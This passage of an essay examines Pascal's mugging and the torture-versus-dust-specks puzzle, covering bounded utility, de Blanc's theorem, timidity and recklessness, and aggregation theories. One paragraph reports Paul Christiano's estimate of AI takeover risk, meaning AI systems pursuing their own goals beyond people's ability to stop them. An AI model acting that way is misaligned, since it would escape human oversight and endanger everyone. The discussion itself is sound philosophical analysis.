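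Even with the penalty, evidence can change what you do while barely changing what you believe. Suppose the hole in the sky is a billion times more likely if the stranger is honest. The probability rises from 1/n to 10⁹/n, the expected benefit becomes a billion lives, and you hand over the five dollars while remaining certain that it will do no good. Yudkowsky found this suspiciously clever. He said that if he saw a hole in the sky, he would conclude that his original probability had been a mistake. That is surely the right reaction, but he admitted that it was not logically coherent and that he had not fully specified how an AI should do it.

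He kept the leverage penalty anyway, together with the usual complexity penalty. Without the complexity penalty, a 1/n chance of saving n lives for five dollars would save one life on average, which is an excellent bargain. He called the combination his best current idea and described the problem as "wide-open".

### De Blanc's theorem and bounded utility

Peter de Blanc, a mathematician at Temple University, had discussed the problem with Yudkowsky in 2006. Two months after the post, de Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, showed that it arises even without a mugger. His agent feeds a number into an unknown environment and gets a number back, whose utility it then counts. The theorem has three conditions:

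- The agent's hypotheses include every computable function that fits the finitely many results seen so far.
- Each of those functions has a positive probability, and these probabilities never fall below some positive computable function.
- The absolute value of the utility never falls below some computable function that is itself unbounded.

Under these conditions, the expected utility of any input the agent hasn't yet tried is undefined. The proof lists all programs in order and defines B(x) as the largest number that any of the first x programs returns for the input in question. B exceeds any given computable function at infinitely many values of x. De Blanc turns the record-setting programs into hypotheses that fit the known data and have utilities at least as large as B. Their probabilities stay at or above the computable floor, so infinitely many products of probability and utility have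 an absolute value of at least 1, and the sum does not converge. A computable utility function therefore has convergent expected utilities only if it is bounded. The theorem doesn't apply to the leverage penalty, because dividing by n pushes some priors below any computable floor, which violates the second condition.

De Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, suggests that bounding utility may be the simplest solution, after considering others such as an uncomputable utility function or a smaller set of hypotheses. If nothing can be worse than 10⁵⁰ ordinary deaths, the expected harm from the 1,000-bit threat is at most 10⁻³⁰¹ × 10⁵⁰ = 10⁻²⁵¹ deaths, whatever number the mugger names. The limit has to be low enough, though, because with a limit of 10⁴⁰⁰ deaths the sums would converge but you would still have to pay the mugger.

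In the comments on Yudkowsky's post, Neel Krishnaswami argued that bounding utility loses nothing, because you can replace any utility f with f/(f + 1), which stays below 1 and ranks outcomes in the same order. But the replacement changes which gambles you prefer. For example, an even chance of f = 9 or f = 0 has a higher expected utility than a sure f = 1 on the old scale (4.5 against 1), but a lower one on the new scale (0.45 against 0.5).

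A limit also means that beyond some point further deaths hardly matter. A commenter called g remarked that killing 3^^^^^3 puppies doesn't feel much worse than killing 3^^^^3, and Yudkowsky awarded him a mock prize for scope insensitivity, the tendency to feel about as concerned no matter how many are affected. But g was only describing how people feel, and had added that such feelings may need correcting.

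*Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* (Blair, 2025) argues for a limit on utility, relying partly on a result by the philosopher Vann McGee. McGee constructed an infinite series of bets for an agent with unbounded utility. Each bet looks worth one unit of utility on average, yet anyone who takes them all is certain to lose. One reader compared this to the series −1 + 2 − 3 + 4 − …, which seems to be an endless sum of 1s or of −1s depending on where you put the brackets. Mathematicians conclude from this that some series have no sum, not that there must be a largest integer. McGee accepted that nobody will face infinitely many bets, so his result only weakly supports such a limit.

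Blair's other argument is introspective. When she imagines improving a utopia, each change seems to add less than the one before. The same reader asked where the limit would be. A limit low enough to affect practical choices looks like scope insensitivity, and an astronomically high one makes no practical difference.

Another reader described a utility function that has no upper limit but still gives a finite expected utility. If every planet is worth 1 unit and the chance that the universe has exactly n planets is 2⁻ⁿ, the expected utility is 1/2 + 2/4 + 3/8 + … = 2. But it is finite only because this prior makes large universes unlikely just for being large, which a prior based on program length doesn't do.

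### Ignoring very small probabilities

The remaining repair is to treat very small probabilities as zero. The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed this in 1714, but it is hard to say how small a probability must be. In *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore*, Sotala (2015) suggests ignoring an event if you would expect it to happen less than once in a lifetime of similar risks, though he admits that some arbitrariness remains. mhampton objects that a selfless person may want people to take bets that pay off only after several generations. The philosopher Christian Tarsney has suggested a practical threshold of around one in a billion, but his argument only permits ignoring smaller chances and doesn't require it.

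Whether a risk falls below a cut-off also depends on how you describe it. The blogger Scott Alexander pointed out that you can divide a risk into pieces as small as you like. You could divide a 1% chance of a house fire into ten thousand one-in-a-million chances, one for each way the fire might start, and somebody who ignored every chance that small would never buy a smoke alarm.

mhampton goes through nine policies, from paying whenever the sums say so to going by "vibes", and finds a drawback to each.

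### Bostrom's dialogue and the devil's trades

The puzzle reached academic philosophy in 2009, when Bostrom published a three-page dialogue called *Pascal's mugging* and credited Yudkowsky with the name. In the dialogue, a mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal to hand over his wallet and promises to return tomorrow with many times its contents. Pascal thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the mugger will repay ten times the money, but a much lower chance that he will repay 2,000 times, so raising the offer doesn't help.

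The mugger then claims magical powers and asks how likely it is that he has them and will keep any promise, however extravagant. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion (10⁻¹⁶). The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, and the mugger now offers him 1,000 quadrillion (10¹⁸) happy days for it. Pascal's expected gain is 10¹⁸ × 10⁻¹⁶ = 100 days, minus the one he gives up, so he hands it over. If he made a mistake, it was settling on a probability before he heard the promise.

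Yudkowsky thought these numbers didn't address the problem. He was willing to give odds of less than 1 in 10¹⁸ that a random person controls the Matrix. Ordinary complexity can justify odds like that, but not odds small enough to offset numbers like a googolplex.

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) gives the most general result. In its example, you are on your deathbed and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket worth ten years that works with probability 0.999, then for one worth 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each swap multiplies the prize by ten and reduces the probability of getting it by only 0.1%. You accept 50,000 swaps and die that night, holding a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years that had less than one chance in 10²¹ of working.

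Beckstead and Thomas argue that you have only three options. You can refuse a swap at some point, which means turning down an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a slight loss of probability. They call this timid. You can accept every swap, which they call reckless. Or you can say that each ticket is better than the one before but the last is not better than the first, and give up the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

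Bounded utility makes people timid, and so does ignoring small probabilities, at least in the version that Beckstead and Thomas consider workable. One problem with timidity is that distant events matter in odd ways. If value is bounded and a great many good things happened long ago in remote galaxies, ending extreme poverty on Earth might add almost no value. Another problem appears in a raffle with a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. A timid person might refuse to let that chance fall to 9.9%, no matter how many more lives a win would save. Yet the same change can be made in 1,000 steps, each of which multiplies the lives saved in the 9.9% case by ten and saves one fewer life in the remaining 0.1% case. Every step looks like a clear improvement, but after the last one the 0.1% case saves nobody.

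Reckless people avoid these results, but they must prefer any chance of an infinite reward, however small, to any certain finite reward, which brings back Pascal's original wager. Beckstead and Thomas think timidity is, if anything, harder to defend when the stakes are harms, as in Yudkowsky's version, because extra years of suffering don't seem to become less bad as they add up. The leverage penalty doesn't help here, because it is a reason to think offers like the mugger's are very unlikely to be genuine, whereas the devil's odds are given as part of the story.

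### Is concern about AI a mugging?

Critics soon argued that a charity working on AI risk, Yudkowsky's own cause, could ask for money using the mugger's reasoning, that a small chance of saving a vast future outweighs everything else. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the most careful version of this case. In "Why We Can't Take Expected Value Estimates Literally" (August 2011), he argued that donors should combine any estimate of a charity's impact with a prior about how much good charities usually do.

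A simple model shows the effect. Let the prior for impact be a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and suppose someone estimates an impact of X with an error that is also about X. The combined estimate is X/(X² + 1). A claimed impact of 10 shrinks to about 0.1 and a claim of 1,000 to about 0.001, so wilder guesses count for less. But this result depends heavily on the bell curve, which gives an impact above 40 a probability of less than 10⁻³⁴⁹. That is close to the attitude Yudkowsky later mocked in *Pascal's Muggle*.

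In May 2012 Karnofsky applied his doubts to the Singularity Institute in a long post explaining why he wouldn't recommend it to donors. He accepted that high stakes don't disqualify a cause, but he objected to a charity relying on the size of the stakes when it gave no strong reason to think it could make a difference.

Yudkowsky replied that Pascal's wager fails because its probability is low, not because its stakes are high. He also said that people had begun to call any high-stakes cause a "mugging", which by 2013 almost made him regret inventing the term. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* adds that people routinely insure against one-in-a-million risks, and that most people who work on AI safety think the danger is far more likely than that.

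Some current estimates of the risk from AI are far larger than the probabilities in Pascal's mugging. Paul Christiano, who pioneered training AI systems on human feedback and recently joined OpenAI's board, gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reported his warning for Forbes Australia, and Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes the opening, in which Christiano said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. He meant a world where AI systems pursue their own goals and people can no longer stop them. The headline of Constantin (2026), *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, gives his estimate for the coming year. He may be badly wrong, but 10% is vastly larger than 10⁻³⁰¹, and disputing it means arguing about AI.

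This doesn't answer Karnofsky's complaint, because the chance of a disaster is different from the chance that your donation prevents it. Balfour's mugger exploits this difference. He says that a plague will wipe out humanity unless Pascal buys him a pint, because the brewery also makes the vaccine and is £2 short on its electricity bill. Pascal puts the chance that this is true at one in 10¹⁵, but 10¹⁶ future lives are at stake, so buying the pint would save ten lives on average. The case for working on AI needn't depend on such extreme numbers. If somebody's career lowered the risk of everyone dying by one in a million, it would save about 8,000 of the people now alive on average, without counting future generations. But it is hard to show that a career would have even that much effect.

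## Torture or dust specks: adding up small harms

Pascal's mugging combines an enormous number with a tiny probability. On 30 October, eleven days after posting it, Yudkowsky posted a puzzle that has an enormous number but no tiny probability. You have to choose between two outcomes, neither of which will happen to you. Either one person is horribly tortured for fifty years, without hope or rest, or 3^^^3 people each get a speck of dust in the eye, which they barely notice before blinking it away. Yudkowsky wrote that he thought the answer was obvious, but he didn't say what it was.

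### How the thread went

Yudkowsky told one reader that he was deliberately withholding his own answer because he expected other people to find a different one obvious. Most of the early commenters chose the specks. Some argued about side effects instead. If even one driver in a hundred billion crashed because of a speck, the specks would kill a vast number of people. Yudkowsky said months later that he had ruled out such consequences, but the current post only describes how slight the irritation is.

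Hanson then wrote that "the obvious answer is TORTURE, all else equal", and that many of the commenters probably knew this in their hearts but nobody else had said so. Two readers, Benquo and Sebastian Hagen, had in fact already chosen torture.

Yudkowsky complained that people were finding interesting ways to avoid the question. He asked those who chose specks whether they would pay a penny to prevent all the specks. He asked those who chose torture whether they would still choose it if a googolplex people had to be tortured for a googolplex years. Hagen said yes, because a googolplex is tiny compared with 3^^^3. A commenter called g declined to choose, distrusting any human judgment about such numbers and seeing no need to make one. Yudkowsky thought this was disreputable. He said that people nearly always have reason to mistrust their judgment and have to choose anyway.

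Then he gave his own answer. Hanson was right, and the main instinct behind choosing the specks was scope insensitivity.

The next day, in "A Case Study of Motivated Continuation", Yudkowsky addressed the people who kept asking for more details. MinibearRex, in *[SEQ RERUN] A Case Study of Motivated Continuation*, relays a summary that ends "Grit your teeth and choose anyways." Yudkowsky argued that until you settle on a provisional answer, the discomfort of the choice will distract you from looking for a better one. This conflicts slightly with his advice, two weeks earlier, to hold off on proposing solutions. One reader objected that real moral dilemmas come with a context and that he hadn't supplied any. Yudkowsky replied that he faces vaguer problems than this one in real life and still has to act.

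### The case for torture

Hagen looked at the choice from the position of each person affected. With one option everyone is certain to get a speck, and with the other everyone has one chance in 3^^^3 of being tortured. If the torture is T times as bad as a speck, that chance is as bad as T/3^^^3 of a speck, so everyone should prefer the chance of torture unless T is larger than 3^^^3.

A comment headed *How bad is the torture option?* estimates T. It assumes that people have ten perceptions a second and that a moment of torture is 2¹⁹, or 524,288, times as bad as a speck. Fifty years contain about 1.6 billion seconds and so about 16 billion perceptions, which makes T about 8 × 10¹⁵. (The comment mistakenly drops a factor of ten.) These assumptions are guesses, but if they are roughly right, the populations of a million Earths would be enough for the puzzle, instead of 3^^^3 people.

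James Miller, another commenter, pointed out that people would willingly blink to keep a speck out of their eye. Blinking also makes it very slightly easier for a sadist to capture and torture you, and that extra risk must be far greater than 1 in 3^^^3. Anyone who blinks therefore accepts a greater risk of torture to avoid a speck than the puzzle involves.

The argument still has defenders. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog defended the utilitarian answer in *Infinite Dust Specks Are Worse Than One Torture* (March 2026), and a follow-up post, *Comments on Torture vs. Dust Specks*, includes a version from the philosopher Elliott Thornley. In Thornley's version, nobody knows which of the people they will turn out to be. If the risk of being the one tortured is small enough, everyone would rather take it than get the speck. This version draws on an idea from the economist John Harsanyi, who argued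 in the 1950s that a fair moral choice is the one a rational person would make without knowing who they will be.

However, the gamble leaves out that whoever makes the choice knows somebody will certainly be tortured for fifty years, even though each person's risk is minute. In *[SEQ RERUN] Torture vs. Dust Specks*, a discussion from 2011, one reader accepts that a man called John should take a small enough chance of torture to avoid a speck, but denies that a speck in Alice's eye can be measured against torture for Bob. This position is consistent, because the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem applies to how John weighs his own risks, not to trade-offs between John and anyone else. Extending the argument to those trade-offs requires Harsanyi's further step, that whatever is a better prospect for each person is better overall.

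One commenter argued from repetition by imagining that you faced the same choice 10¹⁷ times in fifty years. If you chose specks every time, each of the 3^^^3 people would get about 63 million specks a second, which would blind them. Yudkowsky held that an action that is bad when repeated is normally bad when done once. But specks that arrive together in the same eye do a different kind of damage. Paul Gowder, the thread's fiercest critic of utilitarianism, remarked elsewhere on the blog that slapping 100 people once each is a series of slaps, but slapping one person 100 times is a beating.

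### A chain from torture to specks

The strongest argument came from a commenter called Recovering irrationalist. He proposed that torturing 10¹⁰⁰⁰ people for a given length of time is worse than torturing one person for twice as long. Fifty years of torture for one person is then less bad than twenty-five years for 10¹⁰⁰⁰ people, which is less bad than twelve and a half years for 10²⁰⁰⁰, and so on. After 41 halvings, the torture lasts less than a millisecond and there are 10⁴¹⁰⁰⁰ victims. He used similar steps to get from very brief torture to constant specks, and from constant specks to a single speck.

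Yudkowsky called this a much stronger version of what he would have said himself. He used a similar chain in "Circular Altruism" in January 2008, where he asked readers to compare torturing one person for fifty years with torturing a googol (10¹⁰⁰) people for one second less than fifty years each. He wrote that he gave up on readers who preferred the second option.

The details of the chain hardly matter, because 3^^^3 is so large. Suppose it takes a thousand steps to get from torture to a speck, and each step multiplies the number of victims by a million. The last step then has 10⁶⁰⁰⁰ people, a number you could write out on a few pages. Even 3^^4, which is far smaller than 3^^^3, has 3.6 trillion digits.

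If every step makes things worse, and "worse than" is transitive, then the specks are worse than the torture. Anyone who disagrees has to reject a particular step or give up transitivity. One commenter suggested that moral judgments needn't be transitive. But then you would pay a penny to replace the specks with a slightly worse harm to far fewer people, another penny for the next step, and so on until you reached the torture, and then you would pay to get back to the specks, where you started.

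### Ways to resist the total

The simplest reply is that a speck is too slight to count, and 3^^^3 times zero is zero. Yudkowsky used the penny to test this. Some readers said they wouldn't pay, while others said they would, but only in case the specks had unforeseen effects. One reader in 2011 argued that a speck counts for nothing because people forget it at once. Another asked whether the torture would also count for nothing if somebody erased the victim's memory of it. Even if a speck counts for nothing, the same puzzle arises with a stubbed toe or a mild headache, and most people who chose specks would presumably not change their answer.

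A better reply is that harms to different people don't add up, because nobody experiences the total. A reader commenting on *Infinite Dust Specks Are Worse Than One Torture* writes that a trillion specks in a trillion eyes "never 'meet' to form a collective mountain of pain". That is true, but two murders are worse than one even though no single person suffers both.

One argument from the 2011 discussion compares the two outcomes without adding up pain. Suppose a speck adds one unit of pain and the torture adds a trillion. Imagine a trillion people whose pain already ranges from 0 to 999,999,999,999 units, with one person at each level, plus Alice, who is at 0. If each of the trillion gets a speck, they all move up one level and Alice stays at 0, so the levels run from 0 to a trillion. If Alice is tortured instead, she goes to a trillion and the others stay where they are, so the levels again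 run from 0 to a trillion. The two outcomes contain exactly the same pains and differ only in who has them. A critic in the thread accepted this case but replied that everyone in the puzzle could start at 0. The argument also assumes that one more speck matters as much to somebody in agony as to somebody who is comfortable, which is doubtful. Still, the case shows that spreading pain thinly isn't always better.

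Other readers put torture in a higher category, so that no number of specks could outweigh it. There must then be a sharp line somewhere along the chain. One comment describes it as the point where you would rather let 3^^^3 people suffer 9.99 seconds of torture than let one person suffer 10.01. In *The “Intuitions” Behind “Utilitarianism”*, also from January 2008, Yudkowsky raises a further problem, citing the computer scientist Peter Norvig's remark about Asimov's robots, whose First Law forbids them to harm people. If that law had strict priority, the other laws would never affect a robot's actions, because some tiny risk of harm would always decide them. Likewise, almost anything you do slightly changes the chance of torture somewhere, so if torture came strictly first, you would never have a reason to avoid a speck.

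It is also possible to count further victims for less and less. A commenter proposed ranking the harms from worst to least and dividing the nth by n². Since

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … = π²/6 ≈ 1.645,

even 3^^^3 specks would count for less than two. The weights have to shrink about this fast. If you divide by n instead, the total grows roughly as the logarithm of the number of people, and taking the logarithm of 3^^^3 removes only one of its 7.6 trillion layers of exponents. Yudkowsky had already said that any such rule would have to be "effectively flat".

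But a flat rule gives terrible answers in other cases. If the harm of torture is proportional to its length, torturing every person on Earth for thirty years would count as less than 1.645 × 30, or about 49, years of torture for one person. Under the rule, that would be better than torturing a single victim for fifty years. Even if choosing the specks is right, the rule reaches that answer only by giving almost no weight to most of the people harmed.

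A looser limit than this can also have a strange effect. Suppose that S specks cause a total harm of S/(S + 1), which never reaches 1. The first million specks then cause nearly one unit of harm, but if a million people on a distant planet have already had specks, the next million cause only about 0.0000005 of a unit. How much your action matters would depend on people you will never meet and can't affect. Yudkowsky thought this was a good reason to add up lives and harms in the ordinary way, since three lives are one and one and one no matter how many others exist.

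### Gowder's objection and the philosophers

Gowder thought that Hanson and Yudkowsky were treating a disputed theory as arithmetic. He said their answer was obvious only if you made three assumptions: that you can add pleasure and pain across different people and times, that all pleasures and pains lie on a single scale, and that we ought to choose the world with more pleasure and less pain. He claimed that almost nobody who had thought seriously about them believed all three. A reader who had studied moral philosophy for years disagreed. He knew professional philosophers who would choose the torture, and he pointed out that the chain doesn't depend on a theory of pain, only on a series of comparisons that most people accept.

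Gowder also objected that Yudkowsky was relying on his own intuitions. Yudkowsky agreed that there is nothing else to argue from, but he thought some intuitions deserve less trust because we know how they go wrong. Research he cited found that people valued saving all 57 of Ontario's wilderness areas only 28% more than saving one. In an Israeli experiment, people gave much more to treat one sick child than to treat a group of eight, though the sum needed was the same. He concluded that people's intuitions don't multiply the value of helping one child by the number of children.

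This evidence is good but doesn't quite apply to the specks. Almost everyone agrees on reflection that eight sick children matter more than one, so the low donations are a mistake by the donors' own standards. But many of the people who chose specks had thought about it and still denied that specks add up to torture. Some said they would answer differently if the small harm were a sprained ankle, so they weren't just ignoring the number. The experiments are a reason to distrust a quick verdict, but the rest of the argument for choosing torture has to come from the chain.

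Philosophers had been discussing similar cases for a decade. In "Comparing Harms" (1997), Alastair Norcross argued that some number of mild headaches is worse than a death. He noted that a lower speed limit would save lives, and that people reject one merely for convenience. T. M. Scanlon took the opposite view in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). In his example, a technician, Jones, is trapped in a television station's transmitter room, suffering painful electric shocks, and the only way to free him is to interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match. Scanlon thinks we should rescue him however many people are watching, because each viewer would miss only part of a match and no single viewer's complaint is nearly as serious as Jones's.

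Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels, also writing in the 1990s, used chains much like Recovering irrationalist's. They found every step convincing and the conclusion unbelievable, and decided that "better than" isn't transitive. Their chains can run within one life, trading intense pain for milder pain that lasts much longer, so the separateness of people can't be the whole explanation.

The philosopher Warren Quinn's self-torturer is another case of this kind. He wears a device that runs an electric current through his body, and each week he can collect $10,000 by turning it up an amount too small to feel. Each increase seems worth the money, but he ends up in such agony that he would give it all back to start again. White (2017) rejects the suggestion that we should simply judge the whole pattern of choices separately from the individual ones, and argues that a rational assessment doesn't depend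 on any plan the man has actually made. The case is a reason to distrust a long run of small comparisons, but it depends on steps too small to notice, and the chain from torture to specks can use larger ones.

More recent theories of limited aggregation try to keep Scanlon's verdict without ignoring numbers entirely. Alex Voorhoeve's version, from 2014, counts a person's claim only if it is serious enough compared with the strongest claim on the other side. His test is whether that person could reasonably put their own interest ahead of the interest of whoever has the strongest claim. This makes sense of a common reply in the comments on Yudkowsky's post, that any decent person would accept a speck to save somebody from torture. Nobody could reasonably refuse, so the specks don't count. A broken leg might count against losing both legs, and losing both legs against death, even if a broken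 leg never counts against death. The theory can therefore reject the argument that moves from torture to specks in small steps.

Theories of limited aggregation have difficulty with risk. Most people would accept a one-in-a-billion risk of death to avoid a bad headache. If a billion people make that trade, on average one dies and the others avoid headaches, which is the kind of outcome limited aggregation was supposed to rule out. In "Always Aggregate" (2018), Joe Horton used cases like this to argue that no theory of limited aggregation can work. His argument is essentially Hagen's gamble with more realistic numbers, and it depends on the same step from each person's prospects to what is best overall. Someone who rejects that step can keep the theory, but has to forbid a trade that everyone involved wants.

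### Hanson's case study

After 85 comments, Hanson suggested using the thread as a case study in disagreement. He wanted to count who took each side and compare their relevant expertise. He was disturbed that he and Yudkowsky were in the minority, but slightly comforted that the two of them seemed to know more decision theory than most.

His unease fits his wider views on disagreement. In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that two rational people with the same prior can't knowingly go on disagreeing. Hanson and Cowen concluded that most real disagreements come from people trusting their own judgment too much. By that standard, Hanson should have moved some way towards the specks, unless he had good independent evidence that the majority was less reliable.

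Several readers sent in their answers. One who chose specks said he was a cell biologist, but added that this was perhaps not relevant. Gowder said the expertise that mattered was in moral philosophy, and the choice of experts could easily decide the result. Another commenter suspected that readers who knew Yudkowsky's work had guessed his answer and felt less need to post their own, so a count would understate support for torture. Aumann's theorem also concerns matters of fact, and if the two sides care about different things, there may be no fact for the majority to be right about.

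### The two puzzles together

Yudkowsky insisted on an answer for a practical reason. When a tester finds an input that crashes a program, he told g, the programmer should fix the bug even if no user would ever type that input, because the crash reveals a flaw in the code. One commenter replied that human preferences developed for ordinary choices and become mostly noise far outside that range, so there is little to gain from settling what they should be for 3^^^3 people. This seems reasonable for a person, but it is less reassuring for a machine that multiplies whatever numbers it receives, because Pascal's mugger deliberately supplies an extreme number.

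The two puzzles are connected, but the answer to one doesn't settle the other. If harm grows without limit as the number of victims grows, some number of specks is worse than the torture, and 3^^^3 is enough unless the growth is extremely slow. The same growth makes the mugger's threat hard to dismiss, because he can raise the stakes much faster than the prior probability of his claim falls. Yudkowsky accepted in January 2008 that two separate, independent harms are exactly twice as bad as one, so he needed a reason other than a limit on total harm not to pay the mugger. The leverage penalty was his best attempt at one.

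A limit on total harm can defeat the mugger, but it doesn't settle whether to choose torture or specks. With a limit of 10⁵⁰ deaths, you would keep your five dollars. But if the harm from specks could approach but never exceed that of ten tortures, you would still choose one torture over 3^^^3 specks. If the limit for specks were half a torture, you would choose the specks. Someone who thinks that specks never add up to much, but that deaths add up without limit, would also choose the specks but would still have to pay the mugger.
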